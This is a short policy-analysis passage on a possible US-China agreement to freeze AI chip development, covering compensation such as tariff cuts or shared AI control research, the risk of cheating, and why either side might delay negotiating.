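The United States could offer China other kinds of compensation. The Center for American Progress recommends publishing research on how to control AI, and thinks this might help the United States even if China published nothing. Such research is safe to share mainly because it does little to help China catch up, so China may not see it as much compensation. Tariff cuts are worth more to China and would not reduce the time available to respond to cheating. The two governments have already agreed on a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The United States could also reimpose its tariffs if China cheated, but this would make up for only a small part of the damage if China had gained a decisive lead.

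Either government may also prefer to delay an agreement. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they have a reason to wait until a freeze would leave them in a better position, as the Soviet Union was by the time of SALT I. American leaders have a reason to settle early, unless they expect their lead to grow. If both governments expect their positions to improve, both will wait, and by the time they negotiate they will have more chips and less time to respond to cheating.
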